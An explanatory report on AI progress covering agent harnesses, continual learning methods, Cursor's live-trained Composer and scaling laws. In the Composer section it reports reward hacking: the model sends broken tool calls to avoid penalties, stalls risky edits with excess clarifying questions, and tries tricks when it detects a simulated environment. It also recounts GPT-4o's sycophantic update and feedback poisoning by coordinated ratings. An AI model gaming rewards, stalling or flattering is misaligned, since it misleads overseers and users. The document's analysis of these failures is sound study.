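| An agent that plans and corrects itself (LATS) | over 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 |
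| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | 1 |

The first three techniques leave the weights alone but use more compute for every answer. Toolformer changes the weights a little, after which its answers take no more compute than before. Davidson and colleagues counted both kinds of technique, so their overall estimate includes some gains from changing the weights. They took their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. A gain on one benchmark also doesn't make a model better at everything, whereas more training usually does. The estimates are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since built several of these techniques into ordinary post-training. New models start with those improvements, so developers can't gain from adding them again.

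Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that come from neither pretraining nor standard post-training. They distinguish inference gains, from more computation per answer; systems gains, from tools, harnesses and fine-tuning for a narrow use; and asset gains, from combining a model with restricted data or equipment, such as a government's classified files. They don't estimate the overall size of these gains, but they argue that as models get better, elaborate systems become more valuable and simple additions help less and less. One of their examples is Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and found a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. The argument is plausible, but the evidence so far is mostly examples like this one. On ARC-AGI-3, keeping more context added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and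 36 for the stronger Astra at the same effort setting, but the two models were tested on different sets of games.

### How much of the gap between releases they fill

In most comparisons from 2026, the choice of model affects scores much more than the choice of harness. Han and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them in seven harnesses. The best and worst models were about 50 points apart, while changing the harness moved a model's score by 0.7 to 12.1 points, with a median of 3.0. Across several benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites another benchmark, on which scores varied by 16.8 points across twelve models and by 4.9 points across five harnesses. It adds that repeated runs of the same system also differ, so part of the 4.9 points may be noise.

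Results for time horizons are similar. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product did better than the simpler harnesses METR normally uses. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in a basic loop in 50.7% of resamples of the data, close to the 50% expected if the two performed equally.

These comparisons understate harness gains relative to a single release, because they include models ranging from weak old ones to the newest. In the tests by Han and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 scored 42.6% in its best harness and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50.6% in its best, a difference of eight points. Opus 5.5 scored 47.3% in the worst of the seven harnesses, so moving from the worst to the best gained 3.3 points, about 40% of the step between versions. A user who already had a good harness would have gained less by switching to the best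 one.

Some effects are much larger. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68% to 34% when it moved from a programming harness to a general-purpose one. On the biology tasks in *SpatialBench* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in Latch, a third harness. These results are broadly consistent with the smaller ones, because Han and colleagues compared seven well-developed agents that all had what the tasks needed. A better harness can produce a large gain when the starting one lacks something important. After a developer fixes that, the next gain is likely to be smaller.

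Some developers suggest that a harness can make an older model outperform a newer one. In August 2026, NVIDIA reported that Claude Opus 5 had completed every level of ARC-AGI-3's public games in NVIDIA's agent system, which has long-term memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) had reported a score of 30.16% for the model. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to its harness, because the tests also used different reasoning settings and evaluation setups.

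Joshi and colleagues compared model generations more directly. On 74 programming tasks, the older Claude Opus 4.8 with their harness matched the newer Claude Fable 5 without it, at 81.1%. They didn't report Opus 4.8's score on those tasks without the harness, so it is unclear how much the harness helped. On their 53 medical conversations, Opus 4.8 beat Fable 5 even without the harness, by roughly 61 points to 53. The programming result is consistent with a harness making up for a model generation, but it's weak evidence that this one did.

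The harness's contribution is also hard to separate from the model's. OpenAI trains its models with the same retained reasoning and compaction that it uses in its products. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which models fine-tuned on one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Some of what customers gain from a new release may therefore come from training the model to use an existing harness.

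### Whether notes can replace learning

If a harness can supply a model with everything it has found out, the weights may never need to change. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* presents this case before arguing against it. People built aeroplanes without copying how birds flap their wings, and large context windows and good retrieval may likewise provide the benefits of learning without any change to the weights. Notes are easy to write, and a user can read, correct or delete them. They also work with the next model, whereas a change to the old model's weights may have to be made again.

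ARC-AGI-3 provides the best evidence for this view. Its games are unfamiliar, so an agent has to learn the rules as it plays. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and its weights stayed the same throughout. In the Standard harness, it kept notes in its own compact shorthand, such as "extend8 to3" for moving a mechanism. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze game, then added others for fighting and avoiding patrols. Programs like these are text, but they also carry out part of the task, so a skill can exist at least partly outside the weights. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) also reports clear benefits on ARC-AGI-3 from letting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 build up its own memory, either alone or together with its own skills and tools.

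One difficulty is knowing what to write down. In Lencevicius's second experiment, inviting the model to keep notes raised its success rate from 7.5% to only 28.5%. The model used the missing fact every time its notes contained it, but they did so in just 21.5% of episodes. A stronger model would probably take better notes. But the problem gets harder over a long job, because the notes eventually outgrow the context window and the harness has to choose which ones to show the model.

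The essay's main objection is that notes may not become skill, because a model reading text probably recombines concepts it already has, while training can form new ones. This is a conjecture, and Astra's invented shorthand doesn't settle it, since the shorthand uses familiar ideas such as coordinates and lengths. A more practical disadvantage is that a model has to process its notes again each time it uses them. Extra text therefore adds computation to every answer, whereas changing the weights takes computation only once. The estimates by Davidson and colleagues involve the same trade-off.

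Notes are also harder to inspect than they seem. Astra's best scores depended partly on private reasoning that even ARC Prize couldn't read. Doing without that reasoning may lower scores only modestly, since Gemini 3.8 Flash got 63 of the Adapter's 72 points with summaries and visible notes, but that result comes from only four games.

The case for notes is already strong for work that takes a few hours, but much weaker for the kind of expertise people build over months in a job. Lencevicius stopped each game after 12 hours at most, and Han and colleagues gave each agent six hours per task, so neither test could show whether notes would still be enough after a year.

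## Changing a trained model's weights from new experience

Expertise that builds up over months may require changing the model's weights. Such changes are quick to make on a small scale. For *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers from the University of California, Berkeley and elsewhere repeatedly updated a model with 8 billion weights. Each update used 500 new examples and took no more than an hour on one machine with eight GPUs. Adding something new without damaging what the model could already do is harder.

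### How new training erases old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting happens because different abilities depend on the same weights. A model with only two weights can illustrate this. Suppose it has one weight for "bank" and one for "river", and it classifies a sentence as about money (1) or not (0) by adding up the weights of the words that appear. Training on ordinary sentences has given "bank" a weight of 1. "River" has never come up, so its weight is still 0.

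The model now trains on a new sentence that contains both "river" and "bank", with a target of $t = 0$. Its output is $y = 1 + 0 = 1$. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$, the gradient (how fast the loss changes as a weight changes) is $y - t = 1$ for both weights. Training moves each weight against its gradient, so with a learning rate of 0.5, "bank" goes from 1 to 0.5 and "river" from 0 to −0.5. The new sentence now correctly scores 0. But a sentence with "bank" alone scores 0.5, which is halfway between "about money" (1) and "not about money" (0).

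Weights of 1 and −1 would have given the right answer for both sentences, so the model could have done both the old task and the new one. The training step didn't reach those weights because the loss covered only the new sentence and didn't include the damage to the old one.

Large language models also forget when they are trained further. Hou and colleagues cite experiments on models with 1 to 7 billion weights, in which reasoning, reading comprehension and knowledge of specific fields declined during fine-tuning. The larger models forgot more, which is a bad sign for frontier models, although the trend may not hold at a trillion weights. On a benchmark called TRACE, models that learned a series of new tasks also got worse at following instructions and lost some of their safety training.

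Some of this loss is less serious than it looks. Hou and colleagues also describe a study of "spurious forgetting", in which a model keeps its knowledge but stops applying it properly to the old task. If a model answers finance questions in a format it has just learned for biology, its score on a strict finance test will collapse, though a little retraining would probably restore it. In the study, keeping the lowest layers of the network fixed largely prevented this kind of forgetting.

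### Ways to limit forgetting

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the two-word model, another step on "bank" alone would raise its weight from 0.5 to 0.75, and if the two sentences kept alternating, the weights would approach 1 and −1. Hou and colleagues continued pretraining models with 405 million and 10 billion weights. They report that replaying a small share of the original data, together with raising the learning rate again at the start, kept performance loss on that data close to negligible. Replay is probably the best-supported remedy for large updates. But the developer has to keep the old data and process some of it again with every update, and a small sample may not protect abilities it doesn't exercise.

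Another approach needs no old data during the update. It makes important weights expensive to move. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which, as IBM notes, DeepMind introduced in 2017. It minimises

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new task. The bracket measures how far weight $i$ has moved from its value after the old task, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$, and squaring it penalizes large moves disproportionately. $F_i$ is the weight's importance to the old task, which developers estimate by averaging the squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities on old data. A weight has a large $F_i$ if a small change in it would have strongly affected the model's answers on the old task. The developer sets $\lambda$ according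 to how much the old task matters relative to the new one.

In the two-word model, the old sentences used only "bank", so its importance is 1 and that of "river" is 0. The penalty keeps the weight for "bank" near 1 and lets the weight for "river" move freely, so training ends with "bank" at 1 and "river" at −1. In real networks, though, most weights matter somewhat to many tasks. Each new task makes more of them hard to change, so the model gradually loses its ability to learn. DeepMind's original tests used small networks that recognised handwritten digits and played Atari games.

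Developers can also keep the old weights fixed and add new ones. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, replaces a large table of weights $W$ with $W + BA$, and training adjusts only the two thin tables $B$ and $A$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ is eight columns wide and $A$ is eight rows high, they hold 65,536 weights together, or 0.4% as many. Removing the addition restores the original model exactly. Transformer reports that Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adapt Gemini models this way, so the method already works on large commercial models. LoRA is less suitable for big changes in skill, and training the same small addition on one task after another can still make the model forget earlier tasks.

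Google Research has tried updating different parts of a model at different speeds. Its Titans design, from December 2024, puts a small memory network next to a frozen core model and changes the memory's weights during use when the input is surprising. Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends this to a series of blocks. The fast ones change almost immediately, while the slow ones barely change and so preserve older knowledge. Google built a prototype called Hope, which, according to IBM, predicted the next token better than a standard transformer (the design behind most language models) and did better on common-sense questions.

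Hope had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights. Google tested how well it retained information, but not whether it could pick up new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that such models were probably just forgetting "a little bit less". Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted that his results were enough to solve the problem.

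Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni have since proposed a "sleep" method, which schedules when information moves from the fast parts to the slow ones. Google publicised it on 27 October 2026, and Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes how it works. While the model is in use, its fast parts take in new information. The model then stops taking input and copies that information into previously unused weights attached to its slower blocks, so the new facts don't overwrite old ones. Next it generates practice examples that mix knowledge from different fields and trains on the best of them. In one test the model learned to translate into a series of unfamiliar languages, with almost no loss on the earlier ones. Another test, of mathematical reasoning, used an open model with 8 billion weights. Google hasn't said that any of its products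 use the method.

How much a model forgets also depends on where its training answers come from. In ordinary fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce text that people or other models wrote, and it may have to change a lot before it is likely to produce that text. On-policy training instead uses answers the model has just produced. Reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more likely, so it mostly shifts probability between answers the model already gives. Hou and colleagues report that models forget noticeably less with on-policy methods. They can still forget, though, and some new knowledge is harder to acquire this way, because training can't reinforce an answer the model never gives.

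Self-distillation partly gets around this. A copy of the model receives extra help, such as a worked example, and the model trains without that help to match the copy's predictions. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes using this method on a model with about a trillion weights. When the model tried to call a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point. The reminder made the wrong tool less likely and a valid one more likely, and Cursor trained the model to match those new probabilities for that turn only. This shows that self-distillation is practical at close to frontier size, but not that it prevents forgetting at that size, because Cursor used it within one training run and reported no tests of forgetting.

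Test-time training (TTT) changes a model's weights while it works on a particular input. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested one such method, In-place TTT, on an 8-billion-weight model. In-place TTT adjusts some weights as the model reads and resets them before the next input. The reset avoids long-term forgetting, but it also discards what the model learned from the input.

A few researchers have let models edit weights directly, without using gradients. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In a separate preprint, a 27-billion-weight model edited itself, and its best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions made no edit or broke themselves. Each session started from the original weights,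 so the experiment doesn't show that gains can accumulate.

### Eight methods on the same model

These results come from different models and tests, which makes them hard to compare. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* put eight methods through the same series of updates on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers gave the model one set of new material after another and tested it on every set after each update. If $R_{i,j}$ is its accuracy on set $j$ after training on set $i$, and there are $K$ sets, they measure forgetting as

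$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}(R_{K,k}-R_{k,k}).$$

Backward transfer compares the model's accuracy on each set at the end of training with its accuracy just after it learned that set. A negative value means the model forgot some of what it had learned. The researchers also measured forward transfer, which is how much earlier training helps on sets the model hasn't yet trained on.

GEPA and ACE improve the model's instructions without changing its weights. GEPA rewrites the prompt, and ACE edits a written playbook. SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. SDFT is self-distillation, which here uses the model from the previous stage as the teacher. GRPO is reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. SDPO trains the model to prefer its own better answers to its worse ones. Cartridges compresses documents into a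 small trained block that the model loads alongside each question. The eighth method, In-place TTT, is a form of test-time training.

The researchers set up four kinds of change.

| What changed | What adapted best | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The task: using tools, then finance, then biology | SDFT, the only method to finish at or above its starting accuracy on all three | GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
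| Facts: Wikipedia entries edited between November 2025 and February 2026 | GRPO, up to 6.2 points above the untrained model, and 1.6 on average | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| Financial markets: predicting share prices from company filings, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT, up to about 62% on future years; Cartridges, 55% to 58% throughout | GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse on future years |
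| An email account altered by the agent's own earlier actions | On three-step jobs, ACE raised a 32-billion-weight model from 32.4% to 46.5%, and SFT raised the 8-billion-weight model from 0% to 40.0% | After SFT, the smaller model completed only 6.7% of ten-step jobs |

SDFT keeps the model close to its previous version, which protects old skills but slows the correction of outdated information. GRPO does not have this constraint, so the reward can change the model more. This helps if the reward is accurate but hurts if it is mostly noise, as with share prices.

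Some of the individual results are less reliable. Many Wikipedia edits only changed formatting or the order of a list, so they contained no new fact to learn. The researchers therefore built a cleaner version with edits that changed facts, and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. SDFT no longer damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but it didn't teach the model the changed ones either. On the last set, SDPO and GRPO scored about 0.22, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. Most of the apparent conflict between learning new facts and keeping old ones had disappeared, and the remaining problem was that the models hadn't learned much.

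A model rarely guesses a fact it has never seen, which may partly explain GRPO's results. If all the model's answers to a question are wrong, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Better training material can help. According to Inc. Russia, researchers at Georgia Tech had another language model turn invented future events into news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers. After training on this material, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79.07% of questions about the events correctly, compared with 53.73% for a competing method. Llama 3.1 reached 73.67%, compared with 63.32%. The models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and searching a database worked better for those. Learning an invented fact, such as who won a World Cup in 2034, is also easier than correcting a belief, because the model has no earlier answer to unlearn.

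The finance result needs even more caution. Training used filings up to 2019, so 2020 was the only future year left to test, and it had 50 test filings. Random guessing on 50 filings would often score seven points above or below 50%, so 62% isn't strong evidence of skill. In the email test, the 8-billion-weight model trained on a stronger agent's successful work, which is useful but closer to copying an expert than to learning from its own mistakes.

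The experiment used small models and about 16 update steps per set, and the researchers say their results aren't a definitive ranking, so SDFT may not be the best method for a frontier model. The results better support the conclusion that no method suits every kind of change. The researchers knew which kind of change they were testing, but a deployed model would receive new tasks, corrected facts and random noise mixed together, and something would have to sort them before the right update could begin.

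### Composer: a new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor's programming model, Composer, is the best-documented case of a commercial model that keeps learning from its users. Cursor had already used the method on its autocomplete model. Its published results for Composer are for version 1.5, which it announced in February 2026 in *Introducing Composer 1.5*.

Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated programming environments. These reproduce a computer well, but Jackson and colleagues explain that they are much worse at reproducing its user. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that Composer can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a higher reward. Live use avoids both problems because the users and their code are real.

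In the five-hour cycle described earlier, the rewards come from user reactions recorded in Cursor's editor, such as keeping an edit, removing it, or sending an annoyed reply. Each update can change all the model's weights, not just a small set of added weights. The tests before release include Cursor's own programming benchmark.

A short cycle makes learning easier because nearly all the data come from the model that Cursor is about to change, which keeps the training on-policy. If Cursor waited for weeks, it would be training a new checkpoint on the behaviour of a much older one. Users' reactions are noisy, so Cursor still needs very large batches of them to make progress, and a company with few users probably couldn't run this cycle every five hours.

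In the live comparison mentioned earlier, response times also fell by 10.3%. If the 2.28% rise in surviving edits is a relative change, a survival rate of 80% would have become about 82%. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, the margin of error or the number of updates behind these gains. The results show that the method can improve a product, but not how fast, or whether the gains would keep accumulating for a year.

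Jackson and colleagues also describe two ways in which Composer learned to get better rewards without doing better work. The first involved broken tool calls, which are requests that other software can't read. Cursor had been leaving cases with these calls out of the training data, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by sending a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task.

Suppose success earns a reward of +1 and failure −1. If the chance of success is $p$, an honest attempt earns $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average. A broken call earns 0, so when $p$ is below one half, the model earns more on average by breaking the call than by trying. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, and an honest attempt could never average less.

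The second problem was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written, so it began putting off risky edits by asking users to clarify their requests. Clarifying questions are often sensible, so no single one would look like a fault. But the reward never discouraged asking too many, and without a correction the rate of editing would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

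Cursor argues that live training makes such tricks more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work doesn't get done. This is a fair point about programming, where bad code tends to cause trouble quickly, but it is much less convincing where users can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

For customers, Composer is better described as having a very short release cycle than as learning continuously. It fits the usual definition of continual learning, because its weights keep changing in response to new experience and Cursor checks that it hasn't lost earlier abilities. But it learns in batches. If a user corrects Composer at ten in the morning, it won't have learned from the correction by five past ten, and the correction may have no noticeable effect on the next checkpoint either.

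Cursor also still makes ordinary releases. It made Composer 1.5 with 20 times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor, on the same pretrained model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a return to pretraining, followed by another large round of reinforcement learning. Composer 2.5 then used 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. Cursor would have had little reason to do this if updating the model every five hours were enough to keep it competitive. So far, Cursor seems to use these updates to refine a model between larger steps.

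### When users reward flattery

A case from OpenAI shows what can go wrong when users' reactions are a poor guide to what is good for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI thought that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to be agreeable.

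OpenAI released the new version because standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trial offered little protection against sycophancy, because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the reward. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It later said it should have paid more attention to the testers.

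The GPT-4o update was an ordinary release that used feedback collected earlier, not part of a live learning cycle. Faster updates could have made the problem easier to fix, since Cursor can replace a bad checkpoint the same day. But on a five-hour cycle, OpenAI could have shipped 14 checkpoints in the three days it took to begin withdrawing the update. If each had been only slightly more flattering than the last, users might not have noticed the change, and OpenAI would have had to work out which checkpoint to restore.

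The type of feedback matters more than the speed. If code is still in use an hour later, that is a fairly good sign that it worked. A thumbs-up on medical or relationship advice shows only that the user liked the answer at the time.

### What keeps general-purpose models from hourly updates

Testing is the biggest obstacle. Composer does one kind of work, and much of it can be checked automatically. A general-purpose model also gives medical advice, translates contracts and refuses to help with weapons, and an update meant to improve one of these may damage another. Transformer reported that at Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out that if a model keeps learning after deployment, earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. A company that released an update every five hours would make about 1,750 release decisions a year, while the safety work for just one model,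 GPT-6 Astra, took weeks.

Updates can quickly make a model worse. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* describes reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-weight programming model with 160 practice tasks. Using one public training recipe, the model reached a reward of about 70%, dropped to 36% within two updates, and then recovered. Training with another recipe collapsed and didn't hold its gains. A basic test would catch a fall that large, but a slow decline is harder to detect. On a test of 1,000 questions with a score near 80%, chance moves the result by about 1.3 points, so a loss of 0.1 points per update would be too small to notice. After 20 updates, or about four days, the model would be two points worse. Developers therefore need to compare each checkpoint with a fixed older version as well as with the one before it.

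Reproducibility matters to businesses that build on a model. Gabe Goodhart of IBM says that AI now "relies on static weights to build trust", meaning that what worked yesterday should work today. A hospital that has spent months checking a model for use with patient records won't want it to change every day. Anthropic has committed to keeping Claude Fable 5.2 available until at least 9 November 2027, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A provider could offer a changing model and a fixed one side by side, but would have to maintain both.

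Privacy is another problem, and it gets worse as updates become more effective. A model that can learn a useful fact from one conversation can also learn a customer's diagnosis or a company's unreleased product, and might then reveal it to someone else. Removing names before training helps, but other details can still identify a person. Cursor's need for large batches happens to give some protection, because one user's data has little influence on the result, but a model that learned quickly from individual people would lose that protection.

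A few deliberately false ratings will usually have little effect among billions of tokens, but on an obscure subject a small group could supply most of the feedback. They might, for example, consistently reward a model for recommending a little-known software package that contains malicious code. A slower cycle gives the developer more time to find the manipulation before it affects other users.

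Separate weights for each user would contain some of this damage, since a manipulated or overfamiliar model would affect only the person who trained it. But a full copy of a trillion-weight model takes up about a terabyte, even at one byte per weight, so a million users would need a million terabytes. Providers also save money by using the same weights to answer many people at once, which they couldn't do if each person had a different copy. Small LoRA additions would be far cheaper, and Transformer compares the memory each one needs to that of a short iPhone video. But the provider would still have to test them, and nobody can run a full set of safety tests on a million slightly different models every day.

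Separate weights for each organisation look more practical. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular companies. According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Trajectory already sells a system that retrains open models on feedback from customers' own applications. Its customers include NVIDIA and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. A law firm has more feedback than one person, can decide which of its data to use, and knows which mistakes matter most. The model would learn the firm's work, but what it learned would stay within the firm unless the firm agreed to share it.

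As of December 2026, no frontier laboratory appears to have announced that it regularly updates a general-purpose model's weights from live use. The new flagships that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in November were all named models with fixed IDs. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, comes closest. *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta* reports that it has fully owned Cursor since August. Cursor developed the five-hour cycle, but SpaceXAI hasn't said that Grok learns in the same way. When Cursor launched Composer 2.5, it said it was working with SpaceXAI on a much larger model, trained from scratch with ten times as much computation, and that it expected the next major leap in capability to come from that work.

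## Smoothly falling loss and suddenly appearing abilities

Cursor had good reason to expect a better model from ten times as much computation. Developers can predict fairly well how much the loss will fall when they train with more computation. They have much more trouble predicting which abilities the lower loss will bring, which is one reason people looking at the same series of models disagree about whether progress is smooth.

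### Why loss falls smoothly

Researchers summarise the relation between computation and loss in a scaling law:

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $C$ is the training computation and $L$ is the loss of the resulting model. $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training would let a model reliably predict the name that follows "my sister's name is". The second term is the avoidable part of the loss. $A$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how fast it shrinks as computation increases.

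In an invented example with $\alpha = 0.1$, ten times as much computation multiplies the avoidable part of the loss by $10^{-0.1}$, or about 0.79. Each further factor of ten removes 21% of what is left, so it lowers the loss by less than the last. If effective compute grows by a steady 3.8x a year, the rate used earlier for the length of training runs, the avoidable part shrinks by about an eighth every year, with no jumps.

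Nobody has fully explained why the curve has this form, but its smoothness is less mysterious. The loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, which depend on many different patterns, from spelling to the rules of chess. Suppose a model learns each pattern abruptly, starting with the most common, and the $k$-th most common pattern contributes an amount proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$ to the loss until the model learns it. After $n$ patterns, the avoidable loss that remains is proportional to

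$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-(1+\alpha)}\approx\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

If the number of learned patterns grows in proportion to computation, this is the second term of the scaling law. Every ability in this example appears suddenly, yet the loss falls smoothly because each one changes the average only a little. Real training is messier, but a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out sudden changes in individual abilities.

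### How a small gain can look like a jump

A gradual improvement can also look sudden if a task gives no credit for partial success. Suppose an agent has to get all 50 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability $p^{50}$.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 | Average number of correct steps | Longest job with at least a 50% chance of success |
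|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 45 | 6 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 47.5 | 13 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 49.5 | 68 steps |

From the first row to the last, the agent gets only 4.5 more steps right on average, but its chance of finishing the job rises more than a hundredfold. A customer would find the first agent useless but might pay for the third. Halving the error rate also roughly doubles the length of job the agent can manage, which is one way steady gains in reliability could produce exponential growth in the time horizon.

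Real agents usually do better than this on long jobs because they can test their work and fix mistakes, which makes the rise less steep. But some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be fixed.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about such jumps mainly between 2022 and 2024, using models much weaker than today's. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which larger language models have and smaller ones lack. If such abilities exist, extrapolating from small models will miss them. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates the jump. If a test of long addition gives credit only for a completely correct sum, scores stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. If it gives credit for each correct digit, the same models improve gradually.

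*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their loss instead of their size. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the checkpoints on 12 sets of questions. Checkpoints with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of model size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb.

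The threshold on the exam questions remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with graded measures, such as the probability the model gave to the correct option. This doesn't necessarily refute the claim that all-or-nothing scoring fully explains such thresholds. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues pointed out the same year, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, that even graded measures of multiple-choice tests depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. A model that gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if it divides the rest evenly among the others, but incorrectly if it puts the whole 0.6 on one of them.

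More training tends to raise the probability of both the correct option and plausible wrong ones. A model may steadily learn that "mitochondrion" is a likely answer to a biology question while also learning that "nucleus" is, and its score won't improve until it learns to tell them apart. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely scores on individual science questions followed training computation. For the raw log-probability of the correct answer, the correlation was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% after they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the available options, and it was lower still for accuracy.

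Both sides were partly right. A model's probabilities often improve gradually long before its answers do, which is why the Olmo 3 team used them to choose its data. But the metric that shows a jump is often the one that matters to users, since a program either runs or doesn't. Even past the thresholds that Du and colleagues found, scores rose gradually, so the thresholds are better described as bends than jumps.

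### Predicting scores from training

More recent work has had some success at predicting test scores directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple and found that a simple formula describes accuracy $Q$ on many benchmarks:

$$-\log Q=\frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

The constants differ between benchmarks. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale accuracy so that guessing scores zero. They chose the formula because it fits the data, but the 50-step example leads to the same form. If each step fails with a small probability $\varepsilon$, then $-\log Q\approx 50\varepsilon$, so if $\varepsilon$ falls as a power of computation, $-\log Q$ does too.

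Suppose ten times as much computation halves $-\log Q$ on some test. This is the same as taking the square root of $Q$, so a model that starts at 1% goes to 10%, then 32%, 56% and 75% with each tenfold increase. A developer who had seen only the first result would probably conclude that the model lacked the ability.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on math word problems. The largest models had only 17 billion weights, however. The fit also left out runs that scored less than five points above guessing, so the method can predict how an ability will grow after it first appears, but it hasn't been shown to predict when it will appear.

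A model's training data also affect which abilities it gains. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports from extensive pretraining experiments that models score higher on a benchmark when the words in their training data match the benchmark's words more closely. A prediction based only on the amount of computation can therefore fail if the developer changes the data mixture.

### OpenAI publishes its loss

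Most of this research used small open models, because frontier laboratories kept their loss figures secret. But on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* covering the company's base models since GPT-3.5. The graph shows their log-perplexity, another name for loss, on a fixed sample of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Private code has an advantage over public tests, which models may already have seen in training. OpenAI deliberately keeps such data out of its training mixture, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary of an earlier OpenAI discussion.

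Pachocki links falling loss to a series of new abilities. The middle column of the table converts each loss $L$ to the typical probability the model gives the correct token, $e^{-L}$, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
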